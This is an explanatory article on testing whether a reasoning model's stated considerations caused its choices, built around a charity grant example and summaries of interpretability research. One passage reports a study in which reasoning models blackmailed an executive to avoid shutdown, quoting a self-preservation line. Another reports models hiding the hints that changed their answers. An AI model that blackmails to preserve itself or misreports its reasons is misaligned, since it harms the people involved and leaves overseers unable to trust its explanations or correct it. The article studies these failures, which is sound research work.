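Some differences between versions are good reasons to answer differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story from another point of view can change how responsible a person seems or how much their intentions stand out. It can also change who is vouching for the facts. If the existing clinic's director had written the charity's prompt, the model would have reason to give the clinic's good record less weight than if an auditor had written it.

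The same applies to some of the sentences the researchers added to influence the models. In one, the narrator admitted that this was not the first time they had reacted this way. That is evidence about the narrator's conduct, so a judge could reasonably take it into account. A remark about the weather gives no such evidence. To tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones, a reviewer can try to state the difference between the versions as a fact that bears on the decision. "The director wrote this" qualifies, but "the new clinic is now option A" doesn't. The reviewer should decide this before running the test, because it is easy to think of a justification after seeing a flip.

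Length can also matter for a good reason, because a model may need a long trace to reach a true consideration. The lease comes up near the end of the model's trace, so a budget that stopped it halfway would probably have produced A, but that would not be evidence against the lease. The charity can instead raise the budget and compare the new traces that mention the lease with those that do not. If B becomes more common only in traces that mention the lease, the extra length probably helped by giving the model room to reach that fact. If B becomes just as common in the other traces, something else about the longer text is probably affecting the choice.

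## Testing whether the stated consideration caused the change

Replacing the end of the lease trace with filler removed the late rise in choices of B, so something in that passage caused the rise. The stated reason is the lease, but that may not be what changed the choice. The model may have already settled on B and then written a sentence about the lease to fit that choice, or something else in the prompt may have led to both the sentence and the choice. A reviewer can test this by altering the sentence and checking whether the choice changes.

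Counting how often a sentence appears alongside a choice doesn't show that the sentence caused the choice. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a model decided whether to interview job candidates. When its reasoning trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the model refused the interview 99% of the time. Yet writing that sentence had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

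### Deleting the sentence

The simplest test is to delete the sentence, keep the rest of the trace and sample new answers. The charity does this with each late sentence. In both traces, the text after the deleted sentence neither repeats its point nor names a better grant.

| Number choosing B, out of 20 | Lease trace | Signal trace |
|---|---|---|
| With the late sentence | 16 | 12 |
| Without it | 6 | 11 |
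| Fall in the share choosing B | 50 points | 5 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the fall | 19 to 70 points | −24 to 33 points |

If the lease sentence had no effect, a gap this large would appear in about 1 in 270 comparisons. Without it, the model chooses B about as often as it did before the sentence appeared, so nearly all of the late rise in B answers depends on the lease sentence. Deleting the signal sentence makes no detectable difference, but 20 answers can't rule out an effect of up to 33 points.

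Deleting a sentence can miss part of its effect, because the model wrote the later text with that sentence in its context. If the lease trace had gone on to say "B therefore looks safer", that conclusion would still push the model toward B after the charity deleted the reason for it. If the reviewer keeps the later text, the test measures only the sentence's direct effect on the answer. To include its effect through later reasoning, the reviewer has to regenerate that text.

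### Generating the rest again

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for every sentence in 20 mathematical traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, drawn from ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that started just after it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, as judged by a sentence-similarity program. Otherwise, many of the comparisons would have been between the original sentence and a paraphrase of it.

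They define a sentence's importance as the divergence between the two sets of answers:

importance = Σ p × ln(p / q)

For each possible answer, p is its share when a different sentence replaces the original, and q is its share when the original stays. The sum is over all answers and is zero when the two sets of shares match.

The charity's earlier resampling gives a rough version of this, without the filter for similar sentences. The share choosing B rose from 5 in 20 before the lease sentence to 16 in 20 after it, a divergence of 0.70. It rose from 8 in 20 before the signal sentence to 10 in 20 after it, a divergence of 0.02. Divergence can't be negative, so chance alone produces a positive value, averaging about 0.05 with 20 samples on each side. With only two options, the difference in shares is easier to read and shows which way the choice moved.

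Forced answers and resampling can identify different sentences as important. In one trace, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20, the wrong answer, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. That proposal raised the share of continuations reaching 19, the right answer, but forced answers did not show the change because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across the 20 traces, forced answers shifted most at calculations, while resampling gave more importance to plans and to sentences that reconsidered earlier work.

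The same could happen in the lease trace. If the model had written "I should check the premises" a few lines earlier, that sentence might have made the model likely to find the lease. The lease would still be the consideration to evaluate, but the change would have started before the model mentioned the lease.

### When the point comes back

A model can return to a point after a reviewer deletes it, so its choice may not change even if it depends on that point. Macar and colleagues therefore cut the trace each time a sentence with similar content appeared later, and generated the rest again. They call the number of rounds needed to keep the content out the content's resilience, and they measure its importance in the traces where it stays out.

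Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. They examined traces in which four reasoning models blackmailed him. Some traces contained statements that look like the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements disappeared after one to four rounds, and their absence barely changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. When the researchers didn't exclude repeats, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. They do not take the small effect of the self-preservation statements as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since it might influence a model without appearing in the text.

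The charity checks the 20 continuations it generated from just before the lease sentence. Six mention the lease anyway, and four of those end on B. Only one of the other 14 ends on B. Excluding the continuations that mention the lease lowers the share choosing B from 25% to 7%, so plain resampling had understated how much the choice depends on the lease.

This correction can exclude too many continuations, though. Once a continuation leans against A, the model may be more likely to look for a problem with the existing clinic. Leaving out every continuation that mentions the lease would then also remove some that would have ended in B anyway.

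A choice can also stay the same after a reason is deleted because another reason still supports it. If the trace also mentioned that the clinic's only doctor was retiring, deleting either point alone might not change the choice. The reviewer should then test deleting each point separately and both together.

### Replacing or reversing the sentence

A reviewer can also replace a sentence instead of deleting it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the blackmail traces. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces changed the outcome little. Sentences that the model generated at the insertion point, and that the researchers selected for the intended meaning, had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten sentences left the nearby reasoning unchanged 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4%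 for the model's own. A handwritten replacement may therefore have no effect simply because it doesn't fit the trace.

The charity can replace the lease sentence by generating many possible next sentences and keeping some that raise another drawback of A, such as a longer journey for some patients. If these move the model to B as often as the lease sentence does, any objection to A may be enough to change its answer. Exchanging whole traces, as researchers do with the moral-reasoning benchmark MoReBench, would not isolate the effect of that one sentence.

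Reversing the content is a stricter test. The charity changes the prompt so that the lease has ten years left, then changes the late sentence to match, including its conclusion about the building. If the model was responding to the risk of losing the building, it should now choose B about as rarely as it did after the deletion, or more rarely. If B stays common, the model may have been responding to any mention of premises. For the signal trace, the reversed sentence would be that renewing a proven clinic sends the stronger signal. If that moves the model toward A, the sentence's content affects the choice, although the charity would still have no reason to care about the signal.

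### Steps that do no work

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested individual steps in mathematical traces by slightly changing the numbers in a step and measuring how much this lowered the probability of the model's original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, where a large drop means that the answer needs the step. They did it again with the numbers in the earlier steps also altered, where a large drop means that the step can support the answer largely by itself.

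A step's score is

½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Averaging the two helps with repeated reasons. If the same valid point appears twice in a trace, the answer may not need the second mention, but the second mention could still support the answer once the first is corrupted.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it changes the answer's probability by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

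Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier reasoning but left a correct self-check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. So a passage where a model appears to catch its own mistake may not influence its answer.

These scores come from forced answers, so they could miss a plan that matters only through later steps, as in the binary-digits example. Changing numbers also suits mathematics better than a decision about clinics. And a reviewer would need the model's token probabilities to measure effects this small. When the choice is near an even split, detecting a difference of half a percentage point by sampling would take about 157,000 answers for each version of the trace.

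### Causes that the trace never states

Deleting sentences from a reasoning trace can't reveal a cause that the trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from each question, gave the model longer and longer openings of the trace, and had it generate the rest.

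The share of continuations reaching the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint influenced many small steps, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back over earlier work. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They argue that the trace is real but biased reasoning, rather than a justification for an answer the model had already fixed.

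The signal trace has the same gradual slope. If the charity's prompt calls the new clinic "ambitious", for example, that word might have influenced the whole trace. The charity can remove the word, add openings of different lengths from the original trace after the edited prompt, and resample the rest. If longer openings still lead to B more often, the bias has entered the written reasoning. The charity should also generate new traces from the edited prompt alone to see whether removing the word makes B less common.

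### Asking the model why it changed

A reviewer might ask the model why it chose B. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested answers to such questions with three reasoning models. The researchers used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with an item that the models almost always included. They then inserted a hint into the trace to make the model leave that item out. For Einstein, the reason given in an extreme hint was hatred for humans, while the reason in a plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

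Without a hint, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. The hints lowered that share by 56 to 93 percentage points. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models often gave reasons other than the hint, such as covering a range of scientific fields.

| Model | Kept the item, extreme hint | Kept the item, plausible hint | Disclosed an extreme hint | Disclosed a plausible hint |
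|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Across the three models, 92% of follow-up answers did not disclose an extreme hint. For Qwen3-235B, the figure was 82%. The models disclosed plausible hints more often.

These rates may understate how often a model would disclose that a hint had changed its answer. Hao and colleagues counted an answer as disclosure only if it restated the hint's reason and presented it as the model's own. They also report as many follow-ups as hinted lists, which suggests that they included lists that still contained the item, where the model had no omission to explain.

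The researchers also found that internal activity during these explanations partly matched patterns linked to sycophancy and dishonesty. The correlations were at most 0.56 and 0.41 across 50 requests in one small model. Maximum values from such a limited test are weak evidence that the models meant to deceive.

An explanation given afterward may therefore omit a reason that demonstrably changed the answer, even when that reason is in the trace. The charity can ask the model about the lease to get ideas for further tests, but the reply doesn't establish what caused the change. The charity should also check that the original trace is still in the context, since some chat systems remove earlier reasoning before the next question.

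The hints were handwritten too, but they had far larger effects than the handwritten sentences in the blackmail traces. They were direct instructions to omit an item, whereas the blackmail edits mostly raised doubts or alternatives. So an inserted sentence can greatly change a choice, but this doesn't show that the model's own, milder sentence had as large an effect.

### Comparing the trace with a fresh start

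When continuations become more successful late in a trace, the reasoning so far may have helped, or the model may simply have had more room to finish. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates these explanations by comparing a partly written trace with fresh attempts of the same total length. The advantage of a trace after t tokens is

advantage(t) = p(t, b) − R(t + b)

Here p is the share of continuations that solve the problem when the model can write b more tokens. R is the share of fresh attempts that solve it with t + b tokens in total.

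Bulut applied this to two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems, for 178 problem-model pairs. He cut each model's trace at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each point, with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens per continuation. He also ran fresh attempts with limits from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

Only one pairing met his conditions for a partial trace with value that fresh computation could not provide. At least 75% of continuations had to be right, the advantage had to be at least 50 percentage points, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens had to be right less than 75% of the time. The trace that met these conditions was 896 tokens long and had an advantage of 75 points. Two other pairings had a large enough advantage, but fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens solved those problems.

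Bulut classed 84 pairings as unsolved, and 43 reached the success threshold within the first 16 tokens, so most pairings had little opportunity to show a late breakthrough. Chance also affects the count, because each cut had only four continuations. If the true success rate is 50%, at least three of four attempts succeed 31% of the time.

Continuing from the existing reasoning was still useful. Thirteen Ministral-3 traces reached the threshold only at the last cut, and for nine of them Bulut could estimate how fresh attempts of the same total length would do. Continuing did better in all nine, by a median of 31 points. For the other four, he used fresh attempts at the closest available limit, and continuing did better in two and tied in two. But fresh attempts with the largest limit reached a 75% success rate in 11 of the 13 cases and matched the continuation's success rate in nine, so the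 existing reasoning mostly saved tokens rather than making the answer possible.

When the token budget increased from 1,024 to 8,192, the share of problems in the final cohort that Ministral-3 solved from scratch rose from 0% to 79%, excluding problems solved almost immediately. Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%.

### What a successful restart says about novelty

The charity can make the same comparison by counting choices of B. After the lease sentence, 16 of 20 continuations choose B, compared with 5 of 20 fresh runs. If both have the same limit on total length, the trace has an advantage of 55 percentage points. But Bulut measures how often a model finds the right answer, and the charity doesn't know whether B is right. A trace that ended with "choose B" and gave no reason could have a larger advantage.

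If the lease also comes up in fresh runs, the model can reach it without the original trace. The lease could still have been new to the computation in that trace, which is the kind of newness that matters for an improvement. The deletion test would still show that the lease affected this choice.

A fresh run can also reach B without finding the lease, perhaps because the other district has no clinic. The charity should therefore compare the considerations in the restarted traces as well as the choices. If few restarts reach B, the original run may have turned up a consideration that is hard to find, or it may have contained an unusual mistake.

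### Reading the choice before it appears

Boppana and colleagues trained probes on models' internal activity. If a probe like theirs predicts B long before the lease sentence, the model may have been leaning toward B before it gave that reason. But a probe can appear to follow the reasoning when it has only learned which question the model is answering.

Bulut demonstrates this with probes that predict success rather than choices. He measured them with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random successful attempt above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. After four tokens, a probe's AUROC was 0.849 across 128 MATH problems. When Bulut compared attempts at the same problem, using 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the AUROC was 0.496, which shows that the probe had mostly learned which problems were easy.

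Pooling the problems hides this because

pooled score = λ × score within problems + (1 − λ) × score between problems

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so the pooled score contains no information about how well the probe distinguishes attempts at the same problem. A predictor based only on the problem can then score highly while scoring exactly 0.5 within problems. In a separate set of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted success using only how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This scored 0.873 without reading the trace.

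A probe can still pick up some information about individual attempts. When Bulut trained one specifically to distinguish attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.556 after 32 tokens. Much of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed.

For choices, the charity would need many traces from its own prompt, some ending on A and some on B. It would train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest, using only activity from before the late sentence. A score above 0.5 would suggest that the text before that sentence already contained information about the final choice.

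Resampling gives a more direct answer for the lease trace. All 20 continuations began just before the lease sentence, with the same text and therefore the same internal state. Since 15 of them ended on A, the choice of B wasn't already fixed at that point. A probe there can't be used to predict which continuations will end on B, because that depends on tokens the model hasn't yet sampled.

### Finding a consideration before the model writes it

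Even if the choice was still open, the model might already have been using the lease. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, released by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces a way to look for concepts like this in a model's internal activity. Its Jacobian lens estimates how the activity at one point in the text affects the model's chance of producing each word there or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Ranking the words by this effect gives a short list of concepts that the activity would tend to make the model mention.

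In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number was in the sentence. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

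A model can use a concept without the word for it appearing in the lens. In a further test, the model chose an adjective to continue a passage that called for one, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. The word appeared only when the researchers asked which part of speech should come next. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token.

The word's presence can also mislead, because mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. The charity's prompt mentions the lease, so finding "lease" in the lens would not show that the model had connected it with patients losing their clinic. A word that isn't in the prompt, such as "eviction", would be better evidence, especially if it appeared when the lease had four months left but not when it had ten years.

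The researcher could then suppress that pattern throughout the trace before the late sentence and sample forced answers at that point. If B became less common, the model had probably been using the risk to the building before it wrote about the lease. If B remained as common, the lease might still have been new to the computation, or the model might have represented the risk in a way the lens missed.

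## Checking the change against the task

The experiments on the two traces showed that the lease sentence changed the model's choice, but showed no clear effect of the signal sentence. They don't show whether B is the better grant. Researchers can best learn how often a change of mind helps, and which comparisons mislead, from tasks with an answer key, where they can look up which answer was right. The charity has no answer key, so it will have to examine the consideration directly.

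### Four outcomes of a revision

With an answer key, we can sort traces into four groups by whether the answer the model first favored was right and whether its final answer was right. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) recorded both answers for eleven models solving 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in pictures and the arrangement of letters. The counts total 2,304 traces.

| First favored answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
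|---|---|---|
| Right | 711 | 33 |
| Wrong | 115 | 1,445 |

The models changed 4.4% of their right answers to wrong ones and 7.4% of their wrong answers to right ones. Of the 148 traces that changed in either direction, 78% improved, partly because the models started out wrong twice as often as right. In Okcu and colleagues' grid game, by contrast, changes toward a best move barely outnumbered changes away from one.

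Training on examples of successful correction may not help much. *First Try Matters* (2025) varied the share of wrong-to-right corrections in the mathematical traces used for training, and the trained models became no better at turning a wrong answer into a right one. Training mostly improved their first answers.

The wrong-to-wrong group includes traces that replaced one error with another, because a model can drop a wrong answer without reaching the right one. Guo and colleagues took points where two Qwen models had identified a conflict but still favored a wrong answer, and had the models continue with or without their earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the wrong answer 25% of the time instead of 57%, and Qwen 3.8 Max 9% instead of 48%. But the share of right answers rose only from 10% to 18% for Plus and from 11% to 16% for Max.

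The four groups also don't reflect why the answer changed. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) considers the reason in conversations where a user challenges an answer. It counts a change as "unsupported yielding" when the model abandons a right answer without new information from the user, and as "rational updating" when the model corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A wrong answer that becomes right after a challenge that offers no new information fits neither category. The signal trace could be such a case if B turns out to be the better grant.

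### Changes of strategy in a million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether changes of strategy make answers more accurate. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every 50 training steps and collected over a million traces. GPT-4o labelled a trace as containing a shift if the model visibly dropped one strategy for another.

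They define an "aha" moment for a particular problem and checkpoint by three conditions:

- At every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
- At every earlier checkpoint, the share of traces containing a shift was below δ₂.
- At this checkpoint, accuracy in traces with a shift exceeds accuracy in all traces by more than δ₃.

The conditions compare groups of traces, so they can't classify a single trace. They also require more novelty than an improvement needs. A model that already solves a problem half the time can't meet the conditions for an aha moment on that problem, but it might still catch a real mistake in one of its traces.

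Shifts appeared in about 6.3% of traces, and fewer than 2% of samples met the full definition. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, and traces without one were right 16.4% of the time. This gap exaggerates the harm, because about five in six of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. On crosswords, the results were mixed. Two analyses of all 83,200 traces gave raw differences with opposite signs, and neither regression showed a clear effect. In a third analysis, limited to the highest temperature, shifts were mildly harmful.

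The researchers then ran each problem a second time with an added sentence telling the model to rethink. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 8.41 percentage points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The paper's introduction links this gain to cases where the model was uncertain, but the figure is an average over all 320,000 pairs of answers. The gain was larger in the fifth of cases where the model was most uncertain about each next token. On crosswords, the overall gain was only 0.45 points.

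In the mathematics pairs, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. A plain rerun should produce about as many gains as losses, so the second pass did help overall. But the model fixed about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones, so accuracy rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started well above 50% accuracy would have become less accurate.

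### Comparing a trace with itself

A trace with a shift and a trace without one may differ in many other ways. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, avoid this by comparing two probabilities at the same point t in the same trace:

- Current-answer accuracy, C(t), is the chance that a forced answer at t is right. They call it the commitment.
- The final-answer forecast, F(t), is the chance that the model will end on the right answer if it keeps reasoning from t. They call it the verdict.

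Stopping helps when C(t), the chance that an answer forced now would be right, is higher than F(t), the forecast chance that the trace will end right. Suppose two traces both have a 50% chance of ending right, but a forced answer would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. The model should stop in the first case and continue in the second, so the forecast alone isn't enough to decide when to stop.

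Nor does an exact forecast reveal harm as the trace goes on. Like the share of continuations choosing A, it has the same expected value at the next step as it has now, whether the reasoning is helping or hurting. Current-answer accuracy can move predictably. Each change in it has an expected part, b(t), and a surprise that averages zero:

C(t+1) − C(t) = b(t) + surprise(t)

Zhou and colleagues call b(t) drift. In their sense, drift can raise or lower accuracy, and a good reason can produce it.

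Now add up the changes from t to the end of the trace. The left side becomes C(end) − C(t). At the end, the current answer is the final answer, so the average of C(end), given the text up to t, is F(t). The surprises average out, which leaves

F(t) − C(t) = the expected sum of b from t to the end

If further reasoning will on balance spoil the answer, the sum is negative, and stopping at t gains exactly that much accuracy.

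To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues forced answers every 512 tokens in MATH-500 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They found the first right answer in each trace that had one within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended, and sampled four continuations from each of these 379 places. Accuracy fell 3.6 percentage points, from 100% to 96.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the places.

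The average risk was low, but the losses were concentrated in a few problems. Twelve of the 379 points came from traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer, and new continuations from those points kept the right answer only 48% of the time, compared with 98% elsewhere.

In a further test, the researchers inserted a one-sentence claim at 90 of these points that the model had made an error and that a different, wrong answer was correct. When forced to answer immediately afterward, the model was right 32% of the time and gave the inserted answer 64% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended on the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% without the inserted claim.

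A flip in the forced answer just after a sentence may therefore be temporary. The charity's continuations from just after the lease sentence are a better guide, because the model had some chance to change its answer in them. But both late sentences come near the end of their traces, so the model had much less room to recover than in this experiment.

### Why accuracy can fall while answers improve

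Researchers often plot accuracy against reasoning length using only the traces still running at each length. The curve may fall because answers get worse or because the easier problems have finished. Let M(T) be the accuracy of forced answers at length T among traces still running then. For a later length T′,

M(T′) − M(T) = change in answers + change in which traces remain

The change in answers is the accuracy at T′ minus the accuracy at T, both measured on the traces still running at T′. The other term is the accuracy at T of those same traces minus the accuracy at T of all traces running at T. The identity always holds because the accuracy at T of the traces still running at T′ is subtracted in the first term and added in the second, so it cancels.

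Suppose ten traces are running at 2,000 tokens and seven have the right answer. Five of those seven then finish, leaving two right answers out of five. By 4,000 tokens, one of the remaining traces switches from a wrong answer to the right one, making three out of five. Accuracy among the running traces has fallen from 70% to 60%, even though the only answer that changed got better. The five traces finishing lowered accuracy by 30 points, and the corrected answer raised it by 20.

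Zhou and colleagues found this pattern between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The curve for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by 8.3 points because a 16.8-point loss from traces finishing outweighed an 8.5-point improvement in answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the curve fell by 4.4 points, with a 24.4-point loss and a 20.0-point improvement. Across six models and two sets of problems, the estimated change in answers was positive in every setting, although its interval included zero with a much longer budget. Even using the right answers to stop each trace at its best point would have gained only about two points.

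Length curves can also mislead when a token limit cuts attempts off before they reach an answer. In one set of traces in *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), letting attempts finish after they hit a 4,000-token limit raised accuracy from 18.5% to 61.6%. The whole gain came from problems that had no finished answer at the limit.

The identity also holds for the share of traces choosing B. If traces that favor A tend to finish early, B will look more common at longer lengths even if no trace changes its choice. The charity should follow the same traces from one length to the next.

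### How far difficulty reconciles the findings

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro find that shifts are associated with wrong answers, while Zhou and colleagues find that further reasoning mostly preserves or improves answers. Problem difficulty explains part of this difference, because hard problems lead to more shifts, more errors and longer traces. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces of the same mathematics problem, the accuracy gap between traces with and without a shift shrank from 18 points to 8.

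The remaining 8 points can't come from differences between problems, but they may come from differences between traces. A model has more reason to change strategy when its current attempt is failing, so an earlier mistake could cause a failure that looks like the result of the shift. To separate the effect of the shift from that of the mistake, a researcher would have to resample from just before the shift, with and without it, as the charity did for the lease. Zhou and colleagues start from a fixed point, but they measure all further reasoning, and shifts may be a small and harmful part of it.

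The type of model probably matters too. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label habits in 15,282 traces from 15 models and computed the "lift" of each habit:

lift = accuracy when the habit is present − accuracy when it is absent

They then held difficulty fixed by sampling eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems, using a reasoning version and an ordinary version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

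| Habit | All text-only models pooled | Same problem, reasoning model | Same problem, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | +80 | +31 | +52 |
| Correcting an earlier step | +12 | +27 | +8 |
| Considering alternatives | +1 | +5 | +3 |
| Expressing doubt | −14 | +1 | −9 |

Traces that express doubt appear less accurate when all traces are pooled, but when the reasoning model's traces on the same problem were compared, doubt made no detectable difference. Traces from that model that corrected an earlier step were much more accurate. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found lower accuracy instead, but they counted changes of strategy, which are rarer than corrections of a single step, and mostly studied models with only brief reasoning training.

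These are associations, and GPT-4o was given the right answer while labelling, which could easily have influenced its judgement of whether a model's confidence was justified. The benefit of self-correction also shrank as models got larger, falling from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 6 at 32 billion in one family of models that read both images and text.

### When a model backtracks

Timing may be another clue. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces of Qwen3-8B attempting 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored how strongly each line retracted earlier work, from 0 to 100.

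On the 2024 problems, nearly all wrong traces contained a backtrack scoring at least 50, but so did about four in five right ones. The first such backtrack typically came after about 2,500 words in right traces and 3,500 in wrong ones. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repair is compatible with success, with "early" measured in words. As a share of the whole trace, that first backtrack came sooner in wrong traces, because the median wrong trace was about 14,900 words long and the median right one about 5,800.

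The clearer difference is that backtracking persisted in wrong traces. In the last 5% of a trace, about 10% of lines were serious backtracks when the answer was wrong, compared with under 2% when it was right. Wrong traces also averaged four clusters of backtracks, compared with 1.2 in right traces, where each backtrack in a cluster falls within 500 words of the one before. On the science questions of GPQA, the same model averaged 0.89 clusters in wrong traces and 0.66 in right ones, a much smaller difference.

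Checking late in a trace is different from reversing late. In a sample of 500 mathematical traces, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) links explicit checking near the beginning and near the end to right answers. The lease and signal traces each contain one late reversal and no cluster, so the charity can't use timing to judge which is better.

### What a revision does to the evidence

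Guo and colleagues also scored what happened to the reasoning at each revision. They scored each state of the reasoning by averaging three marks between 0 and 1, for whether the favored answer is right, how much of the needed evidence the model has found, and how well the answer fits the evidence.

In one puzzle, the letters M and A sit inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered "man-in-the-moon", then read the picture as "M, A in E" and got Maine, which raised the score from 0.33 to 1. It then wrote "Let us reconsider" and repeated Maine. The researchers did not count this as a revision because the answer, the evidence and the fit all stayed the same.

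Altogether they recorded 6,386 revisions that changed the reasoning and cited evidence for the change.

| Class | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Found a better state and kept it | 38% |
| Missed | Found a better state and did not keep it | 22% |
| Ineffective | Adopted a change that left the score the same | 18% |
| Regressive | Adopted a change that lowered the score | 5% |
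| Unresolved | Reconsidered without finding anything better | 17% |

One model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, accounts for a quarter of these revisions and nearly half of the missed ones. Models also did most of the labelling, and two of them agreed only moderately on which passages were revisions. Even so, the classes include a failure that a reviewer could easily overlook, in which the model finds a good point and then drops it. If the model in the lease trace had returned to A after mentioning the lease, its final choice would have given the charity no reason to look for the lease.

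### How far mathematics is a guide

One real error invalidates a proof, but a real drawback of a grant has to be weighed against everything else. A model can also often check a mathematical answer by working backward from it, which probably helped it recover from the false hints. It has no similar way to check whether B is the better grant.

Results differ even between tasks that have answer keys. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, Nyandwi and colleagues found that ordinary models beat reasoning models by 58.4% to 54.1%. The ordinary models skipped steps more often, and did so successfully. After a detected failure, they still reached the right answer in 24.5% of traces, compared with 11.1% for the reasoning models. On MATH-500, however, the reasoning models recovered more than twice as often as the ordinary models.

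A reviewer's idea of good human reasoning can also mislead them about a model's reasoning. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports that logical coherence takes up a larger share of correct traces than of incorrect ones when people wrote them, but a smaller share when models wrote them.

The charity can therefore use the methods of these studies, such as comparing parts of the same trace and holding the problem fixed. But it can't assume that late changes in reasoning about clinics are right as often as those in mathematics. It has to ask whether the new consideration rests on a true premise, whether it bears on the stated aim, whether the model had already counted it, and whether it is weighty enough to reverse the choice. A reviewer can answer these questions first and have human experts rate the answers later.

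### Is the premise true?

The lease sentence combines a forecast with a fact. The fact, that the lease ends in four months, matches the prompt. Reviewers should always check such facts against the prompt, because models misread their instructions often enough that Nyandwi and colleagues label such misreadings separately from factual errors. The prompt could also be wrong, so the charity should check the lease itself.

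The forecast is that a renewed grant might pay for a clinic with no building. "Might" is justified because there is no information in the prompt about whether the landlord will renew the lease, so "will" would have gone beyond the evidence.

The signal sentence doesn't identify a recipient, so the charity has nothing to check. The claim may be true, but it is unsupported, and the charity shouldn't supply a recipient for the model.

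### Does it bear on the stated aim?

Whether a consideration is relevant depends on the task. The charity wants to get treatment to as many patients as possible over the next year, so a consideration is relevant if it affects that number. The lease matters because it ends within the year, and losing the building could leave patients without treatment for up to eight months. If the lease had 14 months left, the same point would be true but irrelevant to a one-year aim, though it would matter if the charity were planning for five years.

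The signal trace has no such path from the signal to patients, so it fails this question even if the claim about the signal is true.

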